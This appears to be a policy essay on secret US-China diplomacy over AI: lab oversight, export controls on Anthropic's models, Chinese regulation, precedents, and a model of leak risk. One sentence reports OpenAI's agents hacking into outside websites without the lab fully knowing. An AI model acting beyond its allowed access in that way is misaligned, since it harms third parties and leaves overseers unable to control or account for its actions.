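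No AI emergency between the two countries has yet tested any of these lines, and the one comparable case is discouraging. Biden and Xi had agreed in Bali to open the strategic channel, but the balloon crisis in early 2023 stopped them. A former official recalled that the Chinese military's reason for not taking Austin's call was that "the atmosphere wasn't conducive". Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing, told Chivvis and Hsia that China "turns access on and off as punishment or reward". China cut him off for three months after the balloon appeared, until the foreign minister called him and suggested lunch.

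## When private companies hold the capability

Kissinger bargained over missiles that the US government owned, but the most capable AI systems belong to companies with their own shareholders, customers and lawyers. An envoy who makes a promise about AI is therefore promising how people who do not work for him will act.

An envoy's promise about private AI labs can be kept only if his government knows what the labs have built, can make them act or stop, and can check whether they obeyed. Suppose an American envoy privately agreed that no American lab would release a model capable of hacking into banks until the government had tested it for a month. Officials in Washington would have to know which models had that ability before they went on sale, and would need the authority to hold one back while a competitor sold its own. At the end of the month, the envoy would have to be sure that the lab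 had handed over the real model and had not secretly supplied it to favoured customers in the meantime. Bessent said in November that he expected to exchange best practices for pre-release testing with China, so a promise of roughly this kind is a realistic test of what the two governments can do.

Kissinger made his mistake about submarine missiles because he consulted no experts at the State Department. To avoid a similar mistake about AI, an envoy has to consult the companies, which understand the systems best. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) recommends that the government work closely with frontier labs on talks with China, so that officials do not accidentally give away commercial or military secrets. It also advises officials to keep the companies' own interests in mind. Consulting more engineers also increases the risk of a leak.

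### What Washington can make its labs do

The federal government finds out about new models mainly because the companies choose to tell it. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to order companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

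Trump's own scheme, dated 2 June 2026, is voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, runs classified tests of what a model can do, and the government manages a review period before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Developers can give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The White House had earlier considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. Industry has considerable influence on such rules, but nobody has shown that this explains the shorter period. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports only that the White House abruptly withdrew a previous version weeks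 earlier, when technology executives had already gathered for the signing.

Mondaq expects that participation may become nearly compulsory in practice, because a developer who refuses risks national security scrutiny and a damaged reputation. That seems right for the largest labs. But the 30 days count back from a release, so a lab that keeps a model for internal research has no reason to submit it. Washington became alarmed about Mythos this spring after Anthropic chose to announce, on 7 April, that the model had found unknown flaws in software. Beijing was also reacting to that announcement, which MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the turning point in the effort to restart talks with China.

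The compulsory reporting rules come from the states. Since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, information not covered by the federal scheme. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours. But these reports go to officials in Sacramento and Albany, and a president's envoy has no automatic right to read them. The federal government has also been trying to limit some state AI laws. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some of them, and the Justice Department's decision to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against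 a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

Washington had far more power to stop a lab than to inspect one. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive requests about hacking and biology. On 12 June the company received an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own employees and people in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

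Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive could cover a company's own staff. The law firm points out that the problem for business customers went well beyond chatbot users. Companies had built Anthropic's models into sales software and coding tools, which might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing.

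Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific reasons. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards. The example it had seen asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it conceded that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It also agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

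Officials then negotiated the model's return with the company. On 26 June they let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later they lifted the controls, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter, according to a Reuters account relayed in the Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for future models. The company also promised government partners wider early access so they could evaluate models independently, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

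An American envoy could take some confidence from the government's power over AI companies. Within hours, the Commerce Department made Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, withdraw its newest product from hundreds of millions of people, weeks after the company had filed for a stock market listing. Anthropic obeyed but said publicly that the order was wrong. Officials didn't always need an order. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

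This power is narrow, though, because an export control covers only foreigners' access and gives officials no say over what a lab trains. If Anthropic had been able to check its customers' nationality, the American ones would have kept access to Fable 5. An export control also can't make a lab do something for Beijing's benefit, such as sharing a test method or a list of software flaws. The controls lasted only 18 days, too short for a court to decide how far the government can use export law this way. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the resulting system "ad hoc" because the government had not decided what its role in evaluating models before release should be.

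Open models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make a model work, and anyone can then download, alter and run the model without the developer's knowledge. The government can prevent publication but cannot reverse it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the Trump administration has put no restrictions on open models and praised their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 AI plan. A secret promise to hold back open models would therefore contradict a published policy, and American developers would soon ask why officials had changed it.

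The accord that Trump signed with company leaders on 29 September addresses whether labs keep their promises, but it doesn't help an envoy much. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised controls to monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. All of this is voluntary. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies will develop standards among themselves. The signatories accept that the measures might one day become law.

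Under this arrangement the envoy could tell Beijing that a lab had hired an auditor, but he would have to ask the lab what the auditor had found. The NSA's tests would give him better evidence, but they are classified, so he could not explain to a Chinese counterpart how they worked. The lab itself may not know everything its systems have done, as OpenAI discovered when its agents hacked into outside websites. More information may come from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump set up on 4 October to coordinate policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the group has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, or until about the beginning of February 2027.

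Washington depends least on the labs in military matters, where the government is the customer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hegseth designated Anthropic a "Supply-Chain Risk to National Security" after he and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, failed to agree on how the Pentagon could use its Claude models. Amodei had refused to drop the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute shows that a lab can refuse even the Pentagon, but the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions concerns the armed forces, which Trump commands, and he can keep an officer in charge without any company's consent.

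### What Beijing can make its labs do

China has had compulsory rules for generative AI since its Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. Before launching a generative AI service to the Chinese public that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies have done so for hundreds of services. The regulator's inspectors can also require a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and no US federal agency has a comparable standing power.

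The rules deal mainly with the content a model produces for the public. Under the accompanying technical standard, a company must test its model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. A lab can pass without anyone testing whether its model can find flaws in a bank's software. The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. Beijing's scheme, like Washington's, is therefore tied to public release and can miss a model in the laboratory. Its questions on hacking and biological weapons are also weaker than Washington's.

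The state has other sources of information. Larger private companies have Communist Party committees, and state funds hold small stakes with special rights in some of the biggest internet firms. The government also supports laboratories that study the technology. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Chinese companies publish nearly all their models openly, so both Beijing's scientists and American scientists can test the released models.

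Chinese regulators have repeatedly shown that they can stop a company. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments firm founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to start. More recently, in December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Beijing has discouraged its large technology companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang said Nvidia could 'be of great service' to China*. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Defends Meetings With Woman US Intelligence Reportedly Identified* reports that earlier this year Chinese regulators also kept out less advanced Nvidia chips that Washington had cleared for sale. Part of this account comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in blaming Beijing rather than its own products for poor sales.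 If it is broadly right, the Chinese state persuaded or forced its own companies to do without equipment that their American competitors were buying as fast as they could.

Beijing would find it harder to control models that Chinese labs have already released. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that Chinese companies publish models openly to embed them in technology at home and abroad, and that Beijing would see American pressure on this point as a disguised attempt to hold China back. Xi could order the companies to stop publishing, but copies already on computers in Brazil or Germany would stay there. A Chinese envoy who promised to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals could fulfill that promise only for models not yet released.

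It is also hard to tell when a Chinese company is acting on its own. In July 2026 Washington accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, of improperly using Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, Beijing may not have known, may have known and not cared, or may have approved. A Chinese envoy could deny all three, and an American envoy would have little evidence to check the denial against.

The same month, the delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that met officials in Beijing also travelled to Hangzhou and Shanghai. It was the first such visit in seven years, but China's biggest technology companies refused to see the delegation. "We were not able to secure many of the meetings we sought," said Mike Kuiken, the commission's vice-chairman, who called this "a data point". Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing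 AI caution*, quotes no government order to refuse the meetings. Analysts told her that the refusal reflected Beijing's more selective approach to AI diplomacy.

They may be right, but the companies had reasons of their own. An executive could easily worry that the commission would use his remarks in its annual report to argue for sanctions. The officials' willingness to meet the delegation doesn't show that the companies decided for themselves, since a government might well meet the visitors itself and keep its companies away from them. Whoever made the decision, American officials lost a chance to find out what Chinese labs were doing. With fewer ways to check the Chinese envoy's word against what company staff say, the American side has to rely on it more.

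On paper, China is better placed than the United States to carry out the month-long test. Chinese regulators could hold back a launch under existing rules, and the companies would be unlikely to complain in public as Anthropic did. But the regulators would have to add hacking to an examination designed mostly for political content, and persuade labs to submit models before publishing their weights. American officials already have classified tests for the relevant dangers but depend on the labs' willingness to take them. Each government could probably delay a public release by its best-known labs for a month, but neither could be confident about what those labs were training for their own use.

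### Lab staff and executives as channels

The companies know more than the officials, so they can also talk to the other side themselves. In July and October 2023, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. IndraStra's *Secret Diplomacy Unveiled* summarises the Financial Times report that revealed the meetings in January 2024. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates in conflict regions, arranged the meetings, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. The White House and officials in Britain and China reportedly knew about the meetings and approved them.

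The meetings were Track Two, though the press called them secret diplomacy. The participants discussed the spread of misinformation, the danger to social cohesion, and the need for more spending on safety research. Unlike the scholars and former officials who usually attend such meetings, the company staff could have made promises on behalf of their labs, with their employers' approval. The account of the meetings mentions no such promise. There is also little sign that the meetings helped prepare the official talks in the same city the following May.

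A lab's decisions can affect diplomacy even when nobody from the lab is negotiating. After announcing Mythos, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations find and repair the flaws the model could exploit. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to the model and Amodei refused. They think access might have helped Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who says the idea is now "politically radioactive" in the United States.

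An envoy could have used that request to bargain. In return for help securing Chinese banks against a new kind of attack, Beijing might make a concession, perhaps a promise about its own models, and Washington would give up less than by offering advanced chips. Amodei had good reasons to refuse, because a model that finds flaws for a defender finds them for an attacker too. But he answered for one company, before either government had agreed on a formal dialogue. After the export order of 12 June, the refusal was also government policy while the controls lasted. If Trump later wanted to offer such help, he would need the agreement of the company, which had already refused.

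Executives are also attractive go-betweens because they travel often, know important people in both capitals, and can use a business trip as cover, whereas Kissinger had to invent an excuse. Wang Huning's meeting with American business people in August suggests that Beijing values such contacts. But an executive can carry a message only if the recipient knows whose it is. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Fortune in October that his company could be "of great service" to the Chinese market. He wanted Washington to relax the export controls, which was also Beijing's main demand. If he had brought Beijing a private offer on chips, his hosts could not easily have told whether it came from Trump or from Nvidia.

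According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Huang resigned in November after reports that American intelligence agencies believed a woman he had a relationship with was linked to Chinese intelligence. IBTimes UK's *Ex-CIA Official Raises Theory US Intelligence Could Have Used Nvidia CEO* stresses that nobody has publicly established the allegation and that China's foreign ministry rejects it.

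The better model for company diplomacy may be Anthropic's negotiation with its own government in June. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei, who had fallen out with Hegseth, took a hands-off role. Brown could commit the company, Lutnick could lift the controls, and each side knew whom the other represented. Washington could use similar talks to find out what American labs would accept before its envoy offered anything to China.

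Analysts disagree about whether people from the labs should join the talks with China. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials to bring technical experts from government agencies. They blame the failure at Geneva in 2024 partly on the US sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Triolo thinks both sides also need to get "lab-level expertise into the room". Government experts have a duty to the state and already hold security clearances. Lab staff know more about the latest systems, but their employers have commercial interests. Back channels involve few people, which favours a compromise in which the envoy consults one or two people from the labs beforehand but does not bring them to the talks.

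### The climate announcement of November 2014

The United States and China have tried something similar to secret diplomacy over privately held technology before, with greenhouse gas emissions. Many people find it obvious that such diplomacy cannot work, because an envoy cannot bind the companies or even ask them without giving the secret away.

On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its emissions 26 to 28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. Officials had worked on the announcement for about nine months, after Obama proposed a joint approach in a letter to Xi, and it surprised the press and most other governments. Unlike Kissinger's back channels, the secret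 talks included the State Department, whose climate envoy, Todd Stern, was among the American negotiators. The officials responsible for climate policy knew about the talks and could say which targets the country might reach.

Most American emissions came from privately owned power stations, factories, farms and cars. In China the state owned the largest power companies, though many steel and cement makers were private. None of these businesses signed anything, and the negotiators did not need them to. Obama was counting on rules he could make without Congress. The Supreme Court had decided in 2007 that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, tighter standards for cars were already in force, and in June 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would limit carbon dioxide from power stations. Xi could set targets through the five-year plans, hold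 provincial officials to them, and direct state companies to build wind farms and nuclear reactors. The result was a parallel statement in which each leader announced what his own government meant to do, without making it conditional on the other's actions.

Obama's part of the bargain soon met legal and political opposition. The agency completed the Clean Power Plan in August 2015, and coal companies and a large group of states sued. In February 2016 the Supreme Court suspended it by five votes to four, before any power station had to comply. Trump announced in 2017 that he would leave the Paris Agreement, under which the United States had formally adopted the 2025 target, and his administration repealed the plan in 2019. Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a second withdrawal. American emissions in 2025 were about a fifth below their 2005 level, well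 short of the pledge.

Power companies nevertheless cut their emissions by about a third between 2005 and 2019, more than the suspended plan had required by 2030. They replaced coal with gas, wind and solar power because these had become cheaper. So the part of the pledge that Obama had tried hardest to secure by law was met mostly for commercial reasons. China got close to its 20 per cent target in 2024, six years early, and its emissions have been roughly level since, though it is too soon to say they have peaked. Critics had said in 2014 that Xi was promising what China expected to do anyway, and the early success gives them some support.

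The 2014 climate announcement shows that two governments can negotiate in secret about emissions that private companies largely produce. It helped to bring about the Paris Agreement a year later. Private ownership caused problems afterwards, because companies that had no part in the talks could go to court. An AI promise would face the same difficulty, with less law behind it. Obama had a statute that the Supreme Court had already applied to greenhouse gases, an agency with decades of experience regulating power stations, and emissions that officials could estimate from fuel sales. Trump has voluntary promises and export controls, which he has used against a particular model only once.

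He also has some advantages over Obama, who had to influence thousands of power stations and millions of drivers. A handful of companies build the most capable American models, and their leaders could all meet in one room at the White House. The shorter timetable may matter even more. The climate pledge had to last eleven years, through three changes of president. A promise to test a model for a month before release could be kept or broken long before a lawsuit reached the Supreme Court.

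A promise to loosen the chip controls would have to last much longer, and Congress could overturn it. In November, several lawmakers from both parties said they hoped to include aggressive restrictions on chip exports in a defence spending package, according to Hindustan Times' *How Jensen Huang’s Affair Spiraled Into a National Security Nightmare*. Obama made his climate announcement eight days after his party lost the Senate, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen sixteen days after his party lost control of Congress in the midterms. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the changed politics in Washington to strain the détente.

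## Leaks: how likely they are and what they destroy

Secrecy gives opponents of a concession no time to organise. An envoy who privately offered China looser chip controls would want Congress to hear about it as late as possible, since some lawmakers already want tighter ones. Secrecy also lets an envoy try out a concession and drop it if the answer is disappointing, and it lets a leader give way without looking weak. Kissinger had all of these advantages in July 1971. Taiwan's supporters in Congress learned about his trip to Beijing four days after he left the city, and they learned what he had said there about Taiwan much later. But these advantages end once someone talks, and a deal on AI needs more people to know about it than Kissinger's deals did.

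### Threats in public and in private

Political scientists have studied loss of face mostly through threats of war. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each leader can at any point raise the stakes, give way or go to war. Giving way brings "audience costs", a penalty that the public at home imposes and that grows the longer the open confrontation lasts. A bluffing leader therefore has a reason to stop early. One who keeps escalating is probably serious, and he may also have raised the penalty so high that he would now rather fight than back down, even if he wouldn't have at the start. A private threat looks almost useless on this account, because voters cannot punish a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard.

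The main objection to Fearon's theory is that voters rarely punish a leader who backs down from a threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for these audience costs and found hardly any. Leaders usually keep their threats vague, warning of "grave consequences" and leaving themselves a way out. The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether the president kept his word. Authoritarian governments facing such threats do not reason about democratic voters as the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard also discuss a weakness in this kind of evidence. If leaders fear being punished, they will avoid threats they might have to abandon, and historians will seldom see anyone punished.

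*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) also considers the domestic audience of the leader being threatened. When a leader is threatened publicly, his own people see whether he gives way, so he may refuse even if he would rather avoid a war. A private threat is less believable but easier to obey. In Kurizaki's game these effects can balance, so that a private threat of limited credibility works as well as a fully credible public one. His example is the Alaska boundary dispute, a quarrel of the early 1900s over the border with Canada. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, writes that states threaten privately "so as not to arouse public sentiment" in the country they threaten.

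A recent dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, shows how this might apply to AI. KPBS reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration had publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models and had threatened sanctions. If Xi had then ordered the companies to stop, he would have seemed to be admitting the accusation and giving in to the threat. If the warning had been private, he could have given the same order without admitting anything.

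The obvious objection to Kurizaki's argument is that the other side may dismiss a private threat. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, found that both kinds of threat made people think a country would stand firm, and that public threats did so slightly more. That fits Kurizaki, who accepts that private threats are less credible, though the respondents were ordinary Americans judging an imaginary crisis, not Chinese leaders. The work of Snyder and Borghard raises a harder problem, because secrecy does little to protect leaders if the public seldom punishes them for backing down.

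However, Snyder and Borghard accept that a leader can suffer politically for a weak policy when his public is hawkish. An American president who loosened chip controls would face this risk even if he had never promised to keep them. Secrecy would help him by hiding the concession until he could show what he got in return. This claim is narrower than Fearon's or Kurizaki's and seems easier to believe.

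### How many people can know

A leader has to weigh that benefit against the chance of exposure. The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions, not estimates.

Suppose an agreement is worth 10. Open talks have a 0.2 chance of success, so they are worth 2 on average. Talks that stay secret have a 0.5 chance of success and are worth 5. If somebody exposes them, the chance falls to 0.1 and the scandal does damage worth 3, which leaves 1 − 3 = −2. With a leak chance of *p*, the secret channel is worth 5(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 5 − 7*p*. It beats open talks as long as *p* is below 3/7, about 0.43.

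The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and for how long. If each insider independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in any month, the chance that at least one of *n* insiders leaks within *m* months is 1 − 0.995^(*n* × *m*). With ten insiders over six months, the chance is 0.26 and the channel is worth 3.2. With thirty insiders over the same period, the chance is 0.59 and the channel is worth 0.8, less than half as much as talking openly. The channel is worth the same as talking openly at about 111 person-months, or roughly eighteen people for six months or thirty people for a little over three and a half.

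A channel like Kissinger's could plausibly involve ten people, counting the envoys, the interpreters and the aides who draft the texts. If the White House also consults two people at each of the six companies that signed the September accord, the circle grows to 22 and the leak chance to 0.48. Secrecy is then no longer worthwhile, even before counting anyone Beijing consults at Chinese labs. If the White House consults only two company people in total, the leak chance is 0.30 and the channel is still worth 2.9.

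Experts also make a good agreement more likely. Adding four of them to the original ten people raises the chance of a leak to 0.34, which is worth it if they raise the chance of success from 0.5 to at least about 0.59. Four engineers could well make that much difference, since Kissinger overlooked submarine missiles partly because he had no experts to ask.

Lab staff may leak more readily than officials, though. Most have no security clearance to lose, and early news about chip controls or a delayed product is worth money to investors. If the twelve company people in the example leaked at 1 per cent a month, the chance of a leak would be 0.64. Lab staff met Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, and people with direct knowledge of the talks described them to the Financial Times within about three months of the second meeting. TodayHeadline's *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret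 diplomacy on AI safety* adds that Google DeepMind knew the details although it had not attended.

An envoy can limit how many people know about the channel by asking experts for facts without giving the reason. An engineer can explain how long it takes to test a model for hacking skills without knowing about the talks with Beijing. But an expert who does not know the purpose of the question cannot point out what the deal is missing.

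Changing the assumptions moves the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the assumptions | Secrecy pays if the leak chance is below | Ten insiders, six months (0.26) | Thirty insiders, six months (0.59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | Pays | Does not pay |
| Exposure adds no cost | 0.75 | Pays | Pays |
| Exposure costs 10 instead of 3 | 0.21 | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Open talks succeed with a chance of 0.4 | 0.14 | Does not pay | Does not pay |
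| Secret talks succeed with a chance of 0.3 | 0.20 | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The row for more successful open talks is probably closest to the truth for modest agreements, since Washington and Beijing produced a dialogue and an incident line in September 2026 without hiding the negotiations. For a trade involving advanced chips, even a 0.2 chance of success in open talks looks generous. The leak rate matters as much as the stakes. If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking each month, the chance of a leak within six months is 0.45 even with only ten insiders, and secrecy is not worthwhile. At 0.25 per cent, the chance is only 0.36 with thirty insiders, and secrecy is worthwhile.

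Nobody knows how often secret channels leak, because historians can study only the ones that leaked or that governments later declassified. Gill and Spirling, who study diplomacy with statistical methods, acknowledge that researchers don't even know which topics governments discuss privately and which in public. Insiders also don't leak independently of one another, because an official who opposes a policy and his allies are all most tempted to leak when a decision is near.

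The rank of the negotiators also matters. In discussing possible direct talks between Trump and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, the political scientists Katagiri and Min argued that the higher the level at which talks start, the less likely they are to stay private and the more both men will posture. Trump and Xi agreed to launch AI talks in May 2026 before their officials had even settled how formal a channel should be.

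### Leaks from 1969 to 2026

The Nixon White House leaked a great deal, and some of its attempts to stop the leaks did more damage than the leaks did. In May 1969 William Beecher of The New York Times reported the secret American bombing of Cambodia. The government responded by wiretapping 17 officials and journalists, some for 20 months, according to *Long forgotten leak hunts* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In July 1971 Beecher revealed the American position in the missile talks.

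The CIA's director of security called that story "devastatingly accurate" in a memorandum released much later. Osborn (1973), in *Press Allegations re Use of Agency Polygraph*, dates the story 22 July, though other accounts say 23 July, and notes that it quoted from a document the White House had sent to Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, only a few days before. The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a conversation between the President, John Ehrlichman, and Egil Krogh* records Nixon's reaction on 24 July. He thought the story could endanger the negotiating position, and he wanted to know why a hundred people had the document. He asked for a new classification for the few papers he considered important, with numbered copies and a promise from every reader to take a lie detector test. He admitted he had no idea how accurate the tests were, but he knew they would "scare the hell out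 of people". Four suspects, one from the Pentagon and three from Smith's arms control agency, took the test and passed.

The leak did not visibly harm the negotiations, and the two governments signed their agreements ten months later. *SALT Secrecy and Advisers*, an attack on the secrecy of later arms talks, argues that Beecher revealed no weapon designs, only the deal that American diplomats were offering the Russians. The Soviet delegation knew the offer or would soon have heard it, so the American public learned more from the story than Moscow did. The harm would have been much greater if Beecher had obtained Nixon's fallback terms, because Dobrynin could have waited for them.

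Nixon told his aides at the same meeting that "little people do not leak". Five months later they found that Charles Radford, a Navy clerk in the office connecting the Joint Chiefs of Staff with the National Security Council, had been copying Kissinger's papers for more than a year. He copied documents at the office, and when he accompanied Kissinger abroad he went through Kissinger's briefcase and kept carbon copies meant for burning. He was on the July 1971 tour from which Kissinger slipped away to Beijing. Two successive admirals passed the papers to the Joint Chiefs.

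State Department historians reconstruct how the White House handled the discovery. Investigators had been looking for the source of newspaper columns by Jack Anderson, and thought Radford was almost certainly that source too. Attorney General John Mitchell warned Nixon on 21 December 1971 that a prosecution would set the Joint Chiefs against him, and advised him "to paper this thing over". Kissinger wanted the chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, dismissed, but Nixon refused. Fox News' *The men who spied on Nixon* says the affair stayed secret until January 1974. The military could see into Kissinger's secret diplomacy and kept quiet about it. The leak to the Joint Chiefs ended no negotiation, but it gave them early notice of policies they might have wanted to fight, and Nixon could not punish the culprits without a public row. An envoy discussing limits on military AI would have to expect similar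 curiosity from the Pentagon.

In March 2025, carelessness caused a leak. Michael Waltz, then Trump's national security adviser, added Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor of The Atlantic, to a group on the messaging app Signal in which senior officials were discussing air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. Pete Hegseth posted the timing of the attack in the group before the first bombs fell. Goldberg waited until the first wave of strikes was over and published his account on 24 March, nine days after it began. Waltz lost his post within six weeks, and European governments read Vice President JD Vance's complaints about having to bail them out. The group had about eighteen members, the largest circle that the illustrative model allows for six months of talks, and an outsider was present almost from the start. None of the officials meant to leak anything, so loyalty tests like Nixon's would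 not have prevented it.

The press reported on the 2026 AI talks while they were still going on. In May, officials told the Los Angeles Times about "quiet discussions" of an emergency channel before Trump arrived in Beijing. In September, Bessent described the New York talks to reporters as soon as they ended, including the American proposal that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that the talks fitted badly with Trump's public statements. On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

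The contradiction did no apparent harm, and the two governments announced the incident line the next day. But these disclosures came from people who wanted the talks to be known, and neither side had made a concession that an opponent could attack. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if a reporter had found Bessent offering chips.

### Existence, content and timing

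A leak can reveal that a channel exists, what the envoys are saying in it, or when they plan to act. The damage depends on which of these it reveals.

News that a back channel exists destroys the channel only when talking is itself a concession, as it was in the spring of 1971. The United States did not recognise the government in Beijing, and Mao had denounced America for two decades, so an early report could have forced Nixon or Mao to deny everything. By the autumn of 2026, Trump and Xi had publicly promised talks on AI, so a newspaper report of an additional private channel would probably embarrass them for a few days.

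Kissinger's secret talks with North Vietnam in Paris survived Nixon's decision to reveal them on television in January 1972, which he did to answer critics who accused him of not seeking peace. The envoys met again that spring, and the parties signed a ceasefire a year after the speech. Kissinger, who was not a neutral judge, later claimed that this channel, and not the official talks in the same city, had moved the negotiations forward, according to an article on E-International Relations.

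Leaked timing is most dangerous in military operations. In the Signal chat case, a warning about launch times could have led to pilots' deaths. In diplomacy, a leaked date mainly helps domestic opponents, who can schedule a vote, a lawsuit or a damaging story for the week before the leaders meet. An agreement with enough support can survive that.

A leak kills a back channel when it exposes a concession before the leaders have committed themselves. For example, an American envoy might offer more powerful chips in return for a promise that Chinese labs will test open models before publishing them. If the offer leaked, American lawmakers would immediately try to forbid the sale, and Xi would seem to have traded control over Chinese companies for American hardware. Both governments would deny the offer and could then hardly return to it. If the same terms came out after the signing, opponents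 would still object, but they would be attacking a finished agreement that both leaders had to defend.

Even a false leak can have this effect. A Tufts University report on secret negotiation warns that relying too much on secrecy invites strategic leaks, "true or false". Negotiators can refute a false leak only by revealing the real terms. The same report warns that people who first hear of a deal when it is finished may feel blindsided and refuse to ratify it. An envoy who wanted Congress to accept a deal on chips would therefore have to tell some members before it was finished, and each of them would be another person who could leak it.

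Many diplomats would reply that this is a reason to hide what the envoys say rather than the channel itself. If everybody knows that two envoys meet, nobody can leak that fact, and their conversation can stay confidential. The strategic channel worked this way. Its meetings soon became public, but it still produced the fentanyl deal. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy and joined unofficial AI talks in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer, told KPBS that people speak more candidly about sensitive issues when they don't need to reach a consensus that would become public.

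The illustrative model can also cover talks that everyone knows about but whose content is confidential. Suppose these succeed with a chance of 0.35. A leak lowers the chance to 0.1, as before, but does no further damage, because the governments never hid the meetings. The known channel is then worth 3.5 − 2.5*p*, where *p* is the chance of a leak. With ten insiders over six months it is worth 2.9, a little less than the secret channel. With twenty it is worth 2.4, compared with 1.8 for the secret channel and 2 for open talks. On these assumptions, a small group does better to keep its talks entirely secret, while a group that has to include lab staff does better to announce its meetings and keep their content confidential.

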